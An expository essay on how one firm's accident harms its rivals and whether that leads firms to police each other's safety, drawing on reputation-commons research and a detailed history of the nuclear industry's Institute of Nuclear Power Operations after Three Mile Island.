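# Shared reputational fate and costly safety practice in hazardous industries and among AI developers

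## How one firm's accident can lead rivals to police each other's safety

Shared reputational fate is the condition in which one firm's failure lowers the public standing, revenue or legal freedom of its competitors. Economists and management scholars have studied it mostly in hazardous industries such as chemicals and nuclear power, where one bad accident can turn the public against every company in the business. A loss that reaches firms with no part in the accident is called a spillover, though spillovers can also be gains. A company that expects such losses has a selfish reason to care how carefully its rivals work, and some industries have responded with common rules, mutual inspection and occasional penalties. The same questions now apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Would an accident at one of them hurt the others,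 and would that lead them to make each other pay for safety?

The desire to protect a shared reputation may not be enough to make firms invest in safety. Safety costs money, and a firm can free ride by spending nothing and still getting part of the protection its rivals pay for. Industries try to limit free riding through self-regulation, in which firms set their own rules and administer them through a joint body, and through peer enforcement, in which firms pressure or penalize a competitor that neglects an agreed practice. Sanctions are the stronger form of peer enforcement and impose a definite penalty, such as expulsion, a higher insurance premium or a report to the regulator.

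Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett gave the problem its usual name, a "reputation commons", in 2002. The name compares reputation to a shared pasture or fishery, where each user keeps the whole gain from taking more but splits the damage with everyone else, so they all take too much. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) explains that firms share a reputation commons when observers can't judge each firm separately, so that one firm's conduct affects how they judge another. A careless firm can then damage the reputation of the others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom had shown that fishing and farming communities sometimes protect what they share, provided that they can negotiate common rules, see who breaks them and enforce them. It is much less obvious whether competing companies can do the same with something as intangible as reputation.

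### How the damage travels

An accident at one firm most visibly harms its rivals through the reactions of customers and the wider public. Barnett and King note that when contaminated spinach made the news in the United States, sales of all salad products fell, including those of producers whose leaves were clean. Activists can also spread the risk. They boycotted and protested against Starbucks and Nike over working conditions at their suppliers, though these were no worse than conditions at rivals' suppliers and in some cases better. Only a few firms were targeted, but because the choice of target had so little to do with conduct, every firm in those industries had reason to fear being next.

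The public seems to generalise more from an accident when it understands the hazard less well. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Elke Weber, whom Barnett and King quote, write that a train wreck may kill many people but cause little wider alarm, while people take a small incident at a nuclear waste repository or a genetic engineering laboratory as a sign of what else might go wrong.

An accident at one firm can also hurt its rivals through investors and insurers. A company's share price falls if investors expect an accident elsewhere to cut the company's sales or raise its costs. Insurers raise premiums or refuse cover. After the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, underwriters grew wary of anything connected with chemicals, even operations that posed no hazard to the public.

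Lawmakers and regulators also impose the same rules on careful and careless firms. The American government could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to fund the clean-up. Barnett and King point out that a single policy for a whole industry is easier to administer and leaves less room for corruption, so a regulator may prefer one even when it can tell good firms from bad. A company may therefore face the same rules as its rivals even after persuading its customers that it is different.

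### Why outsiders punish the careful along with the careless

It is partly reasonable for outsiders to judge a whole industry by one firm's accident. Yue and Ingram observe in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* that firms in one industry use similar technology and management methods. An accident at one is therefore evidence about the rest. Outsiders also lack the knowledge to tell firms apart, or find it too expensive to acquire, and vivid events influence people's impressions of a group more than they should. These causes call for different remedies. Public relations might correct an exaggerated impression, but if every plant has the same faulty valve, the only honest remedy is to replace the valves.

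Economist Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (working paper 1993; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 1996) formalizes the information problem. It starts from the observation that a group's reputation matters only when outsiders see individual conduct imperfectly. Outsiders who saw everything would judge each member on its own record and ignore the group, while members would have no reason to behave well if outsiders saw nothing.

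In the model, an agent meets a new trading partner in each period. Some agents are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who weigh the gain from cheating against the harm to their reputation. The partner may or may not hear that an agent has cheated before. It then offers either a valuable job, which a cheat can badly abuse, or a safer and less valuable one. Write *p* for the probability that the agent will behave. The partner offers the valuable job only if

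*p*(*H* − *h*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *D*),

where *H* and *h* are what the partner earns from the valuable and the safe job when the agent is honest, and *D* and *d* are what it earns from them when the agent cheats.

In the simplest version, where the chance of exposure *x* is the same however often an agent has cheated, opportunists stay honest if *G* < *δx*(*B* − *b*). Here *G* is the gain from cheating, *B* − *b* is what an agent loses by getting the lesser job, and *δ* is the weight on the next period. This requires partners to offer the valuable job. If they distrust everyone, opportunists gain nothing from a clean record, so they cheat and confirm the distrust.

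So the same population can settle into trust or suspicion, and a clean record means different things in each case. In an invented example, 30% of agents are honest, 30% are dishonest and 40% are opportunists, and half of those who cheat go undetected. An agent with no known offence is then about 82% likely to be trustworthy if the opportunists behave, but only about 46% likely if they cheat. Honest agents may therefore lose the valuable job when opportunists cheat, even though they themselves have not changed.

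Tirole also shows that a group's bad reputation can outlast everyone who earned it. Suppose a temporary temptation leads everybody to cheat once. With their records stained, they have less to lose, so they go on cheating. Newcomers have never cheated, but partners cannot tell them from past cheats who were not caught. If the suspicion lasts long enough, the newcomers decide they are better off cheating too. A brief crackdown may do nothing to repair the group's reputation.

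Tirole modelled people inside countries, professions and companies, and later scholars extended this to companies inside an industry. The fit is imperfect, because an industry may have only a few firms, all of them famous, and the press will report every major accident. But outsiders cannot see how much care a firm takes, and when disasters are rare, they can learn little about it from the firm's accident record. A firm with a 2% yearly risk of an accident has about an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and a firm with half that risk has about a 90% chance, so a clean decade is weak evidence of which firm is safer.

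### Measuring a spillover with share prices

An event study estimates an event's effect on firms by comparing their share returns with what the market's movement predicts. Barnett and King's version, which they applied to chemical accidents, runs as follows. For each company they take the trading days before the accident, going back 254 days, and fit a line relating the company's daily return to the return of the whole market:

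expected return = *a* + *β* × market return.

The coefficient *β* measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. If *a* is zero and *β* is 1.2, the share should fall by 1.2% on a day when the market falls by 1%. If the share falls by 2% that day, the abnormal return is −0.8%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of these daily differences through the fifth day after the accident. To measure spillover, researchers calculate this sum for the companies that did not have the accident.

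The change in one company's share price after another's accident means very little, because share prices move for many reasons. Barnett and King pooled more than 30,000 observations from 92 accidents and 735 firms, and asked which features of an accident or a company went with larger losses. Their equations explained only 1 to 2% of the variation in returns, since most of what moves a share in a given week has nothing to do with another company's accident. The method needs only that the other news be unrelated to the accidents. They found that accidents did lower other companies' share prices, and that these spillovers grew after Bhopal. Older studies they cite found similar effects elsewhere. A drug recall by one company took about 1% off a portfolio of 50 rival shares, and when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall.

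The method has limits. It shows that investors expect a loss, but not whether they fear lost customers, new laws or more expensive insurance. A short window can miss damage that takes months to emerge, while a long one picks up the effects of unrelated news (Barnett and King dropped 15 accidents because press reports of them also mentioned other significant company news). Privately held companies have no share price to study. The estimate is also a net figure, so if an accident frightens customers away from a rival but also sends it some of the responsible firm's business, the two effects can cancel out and leave a result near zero.

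### A worked example

Suppose five equal firms each face a 2% risk of a serious accident every year. A safety practice that costs $8 million a year halves that risk. An accident costs the firm that has it $500 million and each of its four rivals $150 million.

A firm deciding alone compares the cost of the practice with its own benefit. Reducing the risk of losing 500 by one percentage point is worth 5 a year to the firm, but the practice costs 8, so the firm declines. Each of its four rivals would also have gained 1.5 (1% of 150), or 6 in total, so the five firms together forgo a benefit of 11 to save 8.

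If all five firms adopt the practice, each gains 5 from its own lower risk and 6 from its four safer rivals. The practice costs each firm 8, so each comes out 3 ahead. But a firm that then quietly drops the practice saves 8 and loses only 5, because it still gets the 6 from its rivals' efforts. The table shows one firm's yearly result compared with a world in which no firm adopts the practice.

| The other four firms | This firm adopts | This firm declines |
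|---|---|---|
| None adopts | −3 | 0 |
| All adopt | +3 | +6 |

Each firm is better off by 3 if it declines the safety practice, whatever the others do. Shared fate therefore gives it a reason to press the others to comply, but no reason to comply itself. Only a penalty above 3 secures compliance, provided that shirkers are always caught. If inspectors catch a shirker one year in three, the penalty has to exceed 9.

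Someone also has to pay for the policing. Bringing one shirker back into line is worth 1.5 a year to each rival, so no rival would spend more than that alone, but the four together might spend up to 6. This is an argument for a joint body, but if inspection costs each member more than 3 a year, it will cost more than the agreement was supposed to yield.

The group can survive some free riding. If four of the five firms adopt the practice, each adopter still gains 1.5, while the fifth firm gains 6 without adopting it. With only three adopters, each adopter's gain falls to zero. When firms are unequal, the result changes, because a company that would lose 900 from its own accident gains 9 from the practice and adopts it without persuasion.

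If an accident instead gave each rival a gain of 50, because the culprit's customers went elsewhere, universal adoption would still save each firm 5 on its own accidents. But each firm would also lose 2 a year in business that other firms' accidents would have brought it. The net benefit would be 3 and the cost still 8, so the firms would have no joint motive to adopt the practice, and each would slightly prefer its rivals to be careless. Even when accidents hurt rivals, universal adoption pays only if each rival loses more than 75 from an accident.

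Real industries mix the two effects. Yue and Ingram describe research on American brewing which found that a prohibition law in one state led to more breweries in neighboring states. But once prohibition had spread widely enough to cast doubt on the legitimacy of brewing itself, the number of breweries in those states fell too. A rival's trouble can be good for business up to a point, and it is hard to know in advance where that point lies.

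### Whether self-regulation needs sanctions

Many economists would conclude from the table above that a voluntary programme without penalties must fail. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) sets out their reasoning. If a programme can't keep bad performers out, they will join because membership makes them look like everyone else (adverse selection). If nobody checks, members can do the paperwork and skip the effort (moral hazard). Membership also gives a firm some protection after an accident, because it can say that it was following accepted practice. All of this depends on outsiders being unable to see what members do.

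Other scholars think that this underrates the effect of managers meeting repeatedly. When a closed-door session reveals a company's poor results to other chief executives, the embarrassment may be enough to make the company improve. A written code can change what managers see as part of their job, and workshops let laggards copy methods that work.

These mechanisms affect the example differently. Shaming is itself a penalty, and it works if the people in charge value avoiding it at more than 3. New norms change the payoffs, because managers come to want the practice for its own sake. Copying helps only where a practice benefits the firm that adopts it, so it would do nothing for a measure that costs 8 and returns 5, unless shared know-how brought the cost below 5. The dispute is therefore partly about how large these effects are, which theory can't determine.

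King and Lenox reasoned that members of a self-regulation programme without sanctions should improve faster than non-members if informal pressures work, and more slowly if opportunism outweighs them. They studied the early years of the American chemical industry's programme and concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later named direct sanctions as the most important condition for success, followed by impartial checks on compliance. Yue and Ingram reach a similar view from a successful case, the New York Clearing House Association, through which commercial banks promoted prudence among members and limited the loss of confidence during bank panics. The association could inspect, punish and exclude members. But its members also belonged to a close-knit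 community with a history of cooperation, where informal pressures would be expected to work, so the case doesn't show how much the penalties achieved by themselves.

Firms that share a fate want smaller spillovers, and the two camps tend to overlook that they can get them without having fewer accidents. Barnett and King suggest that a programme may work mainly through outreach that reassures outsiders before and after accidents, whether or not its members become any safer. Suppose that a publicity campaign cuts each rival's loss per accident from 150 to 50. With risks unchanged at 2%, that saves each firm 8 a year. It also drops the spillover below the threshold of 75. Universal adoption of the safety practice would now bring each firm 7 and cost it 8, so the firms would no longer have a financial reason to adopt it together.

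### What a single firm can do

A company worried about its rivals can try to distance itself from them, join a common programme, or enforce.

Firms may try to distance themselves from their rivals because they can do so without anyone's agreement. Yet Nike, Gap and Starbucks were caught in the backlash against their industries even though their working conditions were better than their peers'. Yue and Ingram add that activists may prefer to target responsible companies, which are more likely to give in. A certificate can help a firm set itself apart, but Barnett and King say it needs entry rules that are too costly for poor performers, benefits large enough to attract good ones, a credible check (usually by an outside auditor), and customers or regulators who can reward one firm and punish another. A general ban doesn't meet the last condition because it treats all firms alike.

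Firms that join a programme share its cost, but the firms that most resemble each other, and so share most of their reputation, are usually the closest competitors. After the 1995 discovery of a sweatshop in El Monte, California, some apparel companies tried to form an alliance against such workshops. Their rivals suspected that this was another competitive manoeuvre, and the efforts failed.

Enforcement faces legal obstacles as well as resistance from rivals. Antitrust rules often restrict penalties that competitors agree among themselves, and King notes that effective programmes have relied on outside pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation. The obvious penalty for a voluntary body is expulsion, but Tirole argues that this threat loses its force when the group's reputation is poor, because membership then brings little benefit. This is a problem for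 industries that wait for a disaster before they organise, because by then membership may be worth less than the cost of obeying the rules.

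## American nuclear operators after Three Mile Island: how they came to inspect each other

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, a relief valve on one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania opened as designed to lower the pressure, then stuck open. Cooling water drained out through it. The operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a history of the rules that followed, blames confusing control-room instruments and inadequate training as well as the valve. An operator at the time needed a high-school education and two years' experience in power plants, only one of them in a nuclear plant, and could pass the licensing exam with 70%.

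*Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) calls the accident a severe crisis but not a catastrophe, because the plant did not release enough radiation to seriously threaten its neighbours' health. The financial damage was much larger. The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, told shareholders in May that it faced bankruptcy unless the government helped with the costs, and four years later the estimated clean-up bill was $975 million (Chen, Linke and Zumwalt, 1983, *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*).

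President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its members wanted stricter federal regulation, but they doubted that obeying regulations would make a plant safe. In October 1979 they told the industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence, arrange independent evaluations of plants, and collect and share reports of what went wrong at each one.

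### How the damage reached other utilities

Americans had mostly welcomed nuclear power in its early years. In a 1956 poll that Walker cites, 69% said they would have "no fear" of a plant in their community. By the late 1970s the technology had many vocal opponents. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a reactor, opened twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island. In polls taken afterwards, the public did not consider the accident a freak occurrence and believed it could happen again.

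Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, report that other companies then faced cancelled plants, tighter safety rules and delays in certifying new reactors. The cancellations are weaker evidence of a spillover than the regulatory changes, because utilities had already dropped many planned reactors in 1974, during a recession. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment that suddenly and permanently increased the intensity of federal safety regulation. State commissions also became more willing to stop utilities from passing plant operating costs on to customers.

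Share prices give a rough measure of what investors expected all this to cost. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) summarises a study of 83 electric utilities by Bowen and colleagues. Five weeks after the accident, the average utility had lost 4% in relative terms, and those with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear plants had lost 6.6%. Utilities with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built Three Mile Island, had lost 6.9%. Investors seem to have expected trouble for nuclear plants of every make, since the gap between the last two figures would probably be wider if they had mainly feared a faulty design, though the two groups overlap.

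Aktar's own analysis covers 88 utilities over four trading days. Every ten percentage points of nuclear capacity was associated with a loss of about half a percent, and utilities already in trouble with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, lost a further 2.6%. He also cites a bond study in which the premium lenders demanded rose for all electric utilities, but much more for those with reactors.

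Chen and colleagues, by contrast, compared weekly returns over the 60 weeks before and after the accident and found a negligible effect on the returns of other utilities, nuclear or not, although their shares became about twice as volatile. But this test could easily miss a short, modest fall. After the accident, the nuclear group's weekly returns had a standard deviation of about 2.1%, or nearly 5% over five weeks, so a drop of the size that Bowen and colleagues found would hardly stand out. The spillover was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

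### "Hostages of each other"

In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company responsible for building or running a commercial reactor in the United States joined and stayed, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). INPO attributes this support to a recognition that any one utility's actions affect all of them. An industry official told Claims Journal (2010) that "we sink or swim together".

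The political scientist Joseph Rees named this condition in the title of his 1994 book on the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*. He argued that self-regulation succeeded because the operators formed a community. They developed what he called an industrial morality, a common idea of how a responsible operator behaves, and put pressure on members who fell short of it. Rees therefore gave weight to norms and shame, which King and Lenox doubted were enough without explicit penalties, but he too thought that norms needed enforcement.

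Shared fate can't explain when utilities began inspecting each other, though. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) notes that supporters of nuclear power already understood in the 1950s that one accident could destroy the industry or set it back many years. Utilities still went nearly two decades without a joint body to inspect their reactors. By the end of 1979, they had seen the accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission had told them to police themselves, and the government was deciding how much further to regulate them.

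### How INPO puts pressure on a member

INPO develops written performance objectives with the utilities and often sets them above the legal minimum. It makes no allowance for an individual member's constraints, such as a labour agreement. A team then visits a plant, watches people work and compares what it sees with the objectives.

Some of the inspectors work for other utilities. In 2007 employees on loan, typically for 18 to 24 months, made up about a third of INPO's technical staff. In 2006 utilities also lent more than 600 people for short assignments, such as a single inspection. They know what a well-run control room looks like, and they take ideas back to their own utilities. At the end of an inspection, the team briefs the utility's chief executive in person, which makes it hard for the executive to claim later not to have been told of the findings.

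INPO also gives each plant an overall numerical rating. In the 1980s the worst was a 5, which it labelled "marginal". INPO shares its written findings only with the member, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at INPO's annual conference where they see a ranking from best to worst. An NRG Energy executive told Claims Journal that the other chief executives then challenge the heads of poor performers about their decisions and how they plan to improve. This depends on attendance, which Wallace, in a presentation on the institute, put at 100%. INPO still holds the conference, and the chair of the NRC appeared there in November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

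If a member resists, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, with the member's board of directors. The final step is suspension. INPO had never suspended a member by 2007, but it expected that a suspended utility would struggle to get insurance.

Utilities insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Its members have authorised INPO to let NEIL read the inspection reports, and NEIL checks them for anything that might make a plant uninsurable. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the things that hold members to account, along with tough language, numerical grades and industry pressure. A utility needs insurance whatever the public thinks of nuclear power, so losing it would be a threat even in a distrusted group, where Tirole thought the threat of expulsion was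 weak.

Unlike INPO, the NRC can fine a utility or close its plant. INPO does not routinely give the NRC its plant reports, though it encourages utilities to share them. If INPO's staff find a defect that the utility has not reported as the law requires, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

### Paying for each other's accidents

Nuclear operators also share legal liability for accidents. Under the 1957 Price-Anderson Act, insurance on the reactor that had the accident pays the first $500 million in compensation to the public. The operators of all large power reactors then split any excess equally, up to a maximum per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

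The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) set that maximum at $158.026 million, and an operator pays at most $24.714 million of it in any year. A 5% surcharge for administrative costs could raise the total to about $165.9 million, according to Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023). With 95 reactors in the scheme, the second layer comes to about $15 billion before the surcharge.

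If an accident did $2.4 billion of damage to the public, the $1.9 billion above the first $500 million would be split among the 95 reactors, at $20 million each. A company with ten reactors would pay $200 million for an accident at somebody else's plant. The operator at fault would also pay only $20 million per reactor towards the $1.9 billion. The act therefore gives every operator a reason to worry about careless ones, but it also spares a careless operator most of the bill. This makes outside policing more valuable and perhaps more necessary.

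In a blog post about insurance, Reddy suggests that INPO arose partly because operators feared these shared payments, but the payments were much smaller in 1979. Aktar puts the total liability limit around that time at about $660 million, of which private insurance covered $160 million. Even if the operators had owed all of the remaining $500 million, they would have paid about $7 million for each of the country's 70 or so reactors. The limit rose to about $7 billion only after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Fear of closure or expensive new rules seems a likelier motive.

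### Peach Bottom, 1987 to 1988

INPO's dispute with Philadelphia Electric is the fullest example of the institute acting against one of its members. The company ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and owned it jointly with three other utilities. Most of the detail comes from a letter that Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. John Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC. The letter gives INPO's version of events, but Austin did not contest the history and wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility.

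INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the company's top two executives. The inspectors returned ahead of schedule a year later and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and sent another letter when managers reacted defensively. In April 1986 he went to Philadelphia to speak privately with the top two executives about a control rod error. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined the company $200,000 that June for a series of operator errors. INPO inspected the plant again in the autumn, saw some improvement and improved its rating from 5 to 4.

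On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant to shut down. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) records that operators had slept on duty, played video games and at times left the control room area unattended. INPO's inspectors had criticised the operators' conduct for years, but the NRC learned of it from General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers had first complained to management without success.

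INPO then formed a panel of five industry advisers at the chief executive's request. In August the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. The plan described the trouble as a problem with the plant, while Pate and the panel thought the trouble started at head office. On 10 September the company's chief operating officer told Pate that an outside consultant had confirmed the company's view. The next day the head of the consulting firm told Pate the opposite, and said he had made this clear to the company weeks before.

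Four days after that first conversation, company managers met the NRC's commissioners in public and repeated that the problems lay mainly at the plant. The chairman, Lando Zech, gave them a tongue-lashing that a spokesman called the strongest he had ever heard from Zech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

INPO rated the plant 5 again that month. In October two executives from other utilities accompanied INPO's team to the company's headquarters. When the team presented its findings, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company at first refused to let INPO see the evidence from its internal investigation. After Pate insisted, an INPO manager read it and found about seven inches of paper with no written analysis. One witness described an occasion when everybody in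 the control room was asleep, and others reported paper-ball fights.

In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate told the board's committee that the plant's staff had lost their jobs or faced other penalties, while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He said the company would not be fixed by moving the same managers into new positions or by hiring a single outsider to run its nuclear operations. He enclosed copies for every director and asked the chief executive to pass the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the top officials of the NRC. NEIL had obtained a right to INPO's reports on the company in 1984, as a condition of insurance, but neither Pate nor Austin mentions a higher premium or a threat to withdraw cover.

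The company then replaced managers from the shift level up to the chief executive, hiring about half of the new ones from outside. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million by the time the NRC voted to allow a restart in 1989. That sum included its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the co-owners were also liable for part of the fine.

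INPO was right about head office, and by going to the board it got past the executives who kept dismissing its findings. But by then the NRC had kept the plant closed for nine months, and the company could not reopen it without the NRC's approval. In the two years before the shutdown, INPO had relied mostly on private warnings and got promises, improvement plans and one slightly better rating. Peach Bottom seems to me much stronger evidence that peer pressure can help a regulator than that it can replace one.

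### What cooperation cost, and why utilities could afford it

INPO's 2007 budget was $81.6 million, mostly from members' dues. That averages about $3 million for each of its 27 members, or roughly $800,000 for each of the 104 reactors then in service. The Peach Bottom shutdown had cost Philadelphia Electric about three times the 2007 budget, even before adjusting for inflation. Members also paid for the repairs, training and extra staff their plants needed to satisfy the inspectors, which probably cost more than the dues.

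Most utilities in 1979 had a monopoly in their own territory, and state commissions set their prices to cover approved costs. A utility could usually recover its dues and safety spending from customers, who could not switch to a cheaper supplier. It also lost no customers by showing another utility how to maintain its pumps.

A utility might still have gained by selling replacement power to one that had an accident. Aktar tested this by checking whether the stocks of utilities with spare generating capacity did better after Three Mile Island, and found no statistically significant effect. Other utilities therefore seem to have gained little business from the accident.

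After the accident, according to Rust and Rothwell, state commissions disallowed more of the operating costs that utilities sought to recover through regulated prices. Shareholders could therefore end up paying for a badly run plant, which gave each company its own reason to listen to INPO.

By INPO's account, the utilities went on sharing safety information after parts of the electricity business opened to competition. Members agree not to use what they learn through INPO for commercial advantage, and they keep cost and marketing data out of the exchange. But the utilities had built this arrangement, and tied it to their insurance, before they had to compete.

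## Whether peer inspection made American reactors safer

American reactors have had no accident like Three Mile Island since utilities founded INPO, and INPO's admirers give it much of the credit. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes NRC chair Ho Nieh as saying that INPO's work makes today's levels of safety and reliability possible.

A clean record of this length is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems. According to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a mid-1990s attack on the NRC by the watchdog group POGO, an NRC commissioner wrote in 1985 that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50-50. If that estimate was right and nothing improved afterwards, the country still had about one chance in four of reaching 2025 without such an accident. Researchers therefore study smaller failures, which are common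 enough to give useful counts.

### Fewer unplanned shutdowns

Most unplanned shutdowns begin with a scram, in which control rods rapidly enter the core to stop the reaction. A scram protects the reactor, but a scram from high power also strains the equipment, so a second part may fail while operators are still dealing with the first failure.

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, followed 47 reactors from 1976 to 1991, through 5,349 runs between one outage and the next. A simple count of shutdowns would mislead, because a reactor that stands idle for half the year can't shut down unexpectedly during that time, and one that has just come back from long repairs is more likely to. They therefore estimated the risk of an unplanned outage at each point in a run:

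*h*(*t*) = *λ*₀(*t*) × exp(*α* + *βx*).

*t* is the time since the reactor restarted, *λ*₀(*t*) is the usual pattern of risk over a run, *x* covers circumstances such as the time since refuelling, and *β* measures their effect. Each reactor has its own *α* in each period, which reflects how well the reactor was doing after accounting for the other terms. If *α* falls by 0.69, the risk halves.

| David and colleagues' results | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
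|---|---|---|---|
| Average run between outages of any kind | 26.1 days | 32.9 days | 53.3 days |
| Share of outages caused by operator error | 9.9% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Risk of an unplanned outage (1976–79 = 1) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

The confidence interval for the last figure runs from 0.46 to 0.56, so the fall was almost certainly real, but it was uneven. Of the 15 reactors with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. The two reactors at Peach Bottom, whose owner dismissed INPO's findings for years, were among the 19 that showed no significant change. In the final period the worst reactor still had more than eight times the risk of the best.

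Unplanned outages are an imperfect guide to the risk of a disaster. Before 1979, Three Mile Island Unit 1 had the lowest outage risk of all 47 reactors, but it had the same valve flaw as Unit 2, which partially melted down that year.

### Output and other measures

The other trends usually credited to INPO are harder to interpret. Reliabilityweb puts the industry's capacity factor, its output as a share of the maximum possible, at 48% in 1971 and an average of 90% in the decade to about 2010. INPO's account of its own work, dated January 2025 and printed in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, gives a median above 93% for capability factor, a related measure of how much a plant can produce. But the 1971 figure predates INPO by eight years, so INPO can't be responsible for all of the rise.

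A plant can also produce more power without being safer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Maintenance* notes that capacity factors rose from about 80% to 90% shortly after a 1996 NRC rule allowed more maintenance on running reactors. A plant that does this spends less time shut down, but a piece of safety equipment may be in parts when it is needed in an accident.

INPO also reports that workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents are near their all-time lows. Reliabilityweb gives an accident rate of 0.09 per 200,000 hours worked in 2010, or roughly one accident a year for every 1,100 full-time workers. These figures measure workers' safety, and a plant can prevent falls and burns but still neglect its reactor's safety.

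Some recent figures are less favorable. INPO reports that scrams increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. The industry also aims to halve consequential events caused by equipment, operations, maintenance and engineering from their 2021 level, but INPO acknowledges that this is proving difficult.

### INPO, the regulator or experience

Every American utility with a reactor joined INPO, so researchers cannot measure its effect by comparing members with non-members, as King and Lenox did in the chemical industry.

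Experience alone is a poor explanation for the fall in outages. Studies of plant output suggest that operators' gains from experience slow sharply after a plant's first decade, but David and colleagues found that improvement sped up after 1985, when most of the reactors were in or near their second decade. Slow reforms in training and control-room design would have begun to take effect at about that time. David and colleagues also doubt that the worst plants improved merely because a run of bad luck had ended, since the best plants did not get correspondingly worse. This doesn't rule out luck, because the best plants could have appeared to stand still if luck evened out while every plant improved. But luck evening out across plants wouldn't explain why the average risk halved.

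INPO's effect is much harder to separate from the NRC's. After the accident the NRC drew up an action plan covering control rooms and training, and hired 146 inspectors, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. In the late 1980s the NRC kept several plants shut for years. By a 1995 estimate quoted in The Nation, the new regime cost owners over 90% of the profits they could expect from running their existing plants. INPO and the NRC both explicitly aimed to reduce scrams and pushed for better training. Utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988, while the number of reactors grew by only 66%.

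Some separate evidence suggests that the regulator influenced safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares reactors by how long the federal review of their operating licence took, and finds that a 1% longer review was associated with 0.4% fewer reportable safety events per month once the plant was running. If that relationship held over a wide range, doubling the review time would be associated with about 24% fewer events. The NRC may have reviewed some plants for longer because they differed in other ways, although the result held after controlling for many other factors.

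INPO's best claim is probably that it improved management. David and colleagues compared 11 groups of reactors that shared a site and an operator, and in ten of them the reactors performed alike. Reactors of similar design and age differed much more when different utilities ran them. This fits INPO's conclusion that the trouble at Peach Bottom came from head office. Camacho also mentions 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This evidence makes it likely that INPO helped, but these studies don't show how much of the credit it deserves.

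### Whether profit did the work

A reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money when it stops. The 27 reactors that improved significantly in David and colleagues' sample together lost 125 fewer days a year to unplanned outages, which saved $48 million a year in replacement power. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs about $10 million. Perhaps owners would have made their plants more reliable without prompting from INPO.

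The sale of about half of the country's reactors around 2000 offers a partial test. As electricity markets opened to competition, utilities with state-regulated prices sold the plants to independent companies that sold power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at the sold reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. In an invented example, if unplanned power changes fell from 10 to 6 at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be a reduction of two. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as national rules, cancels out.

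Hausman found that the sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and that their workers received less radiation, although many people had feared that the new owners would cut corners. She calls the estimates noisy, because such events are rare. According to research she cites by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, the same reactors also raised their output by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year in total. Her explanation is that the new owners had to bear the cost of a shutdown, while a regulated utility could pass it to its customers.

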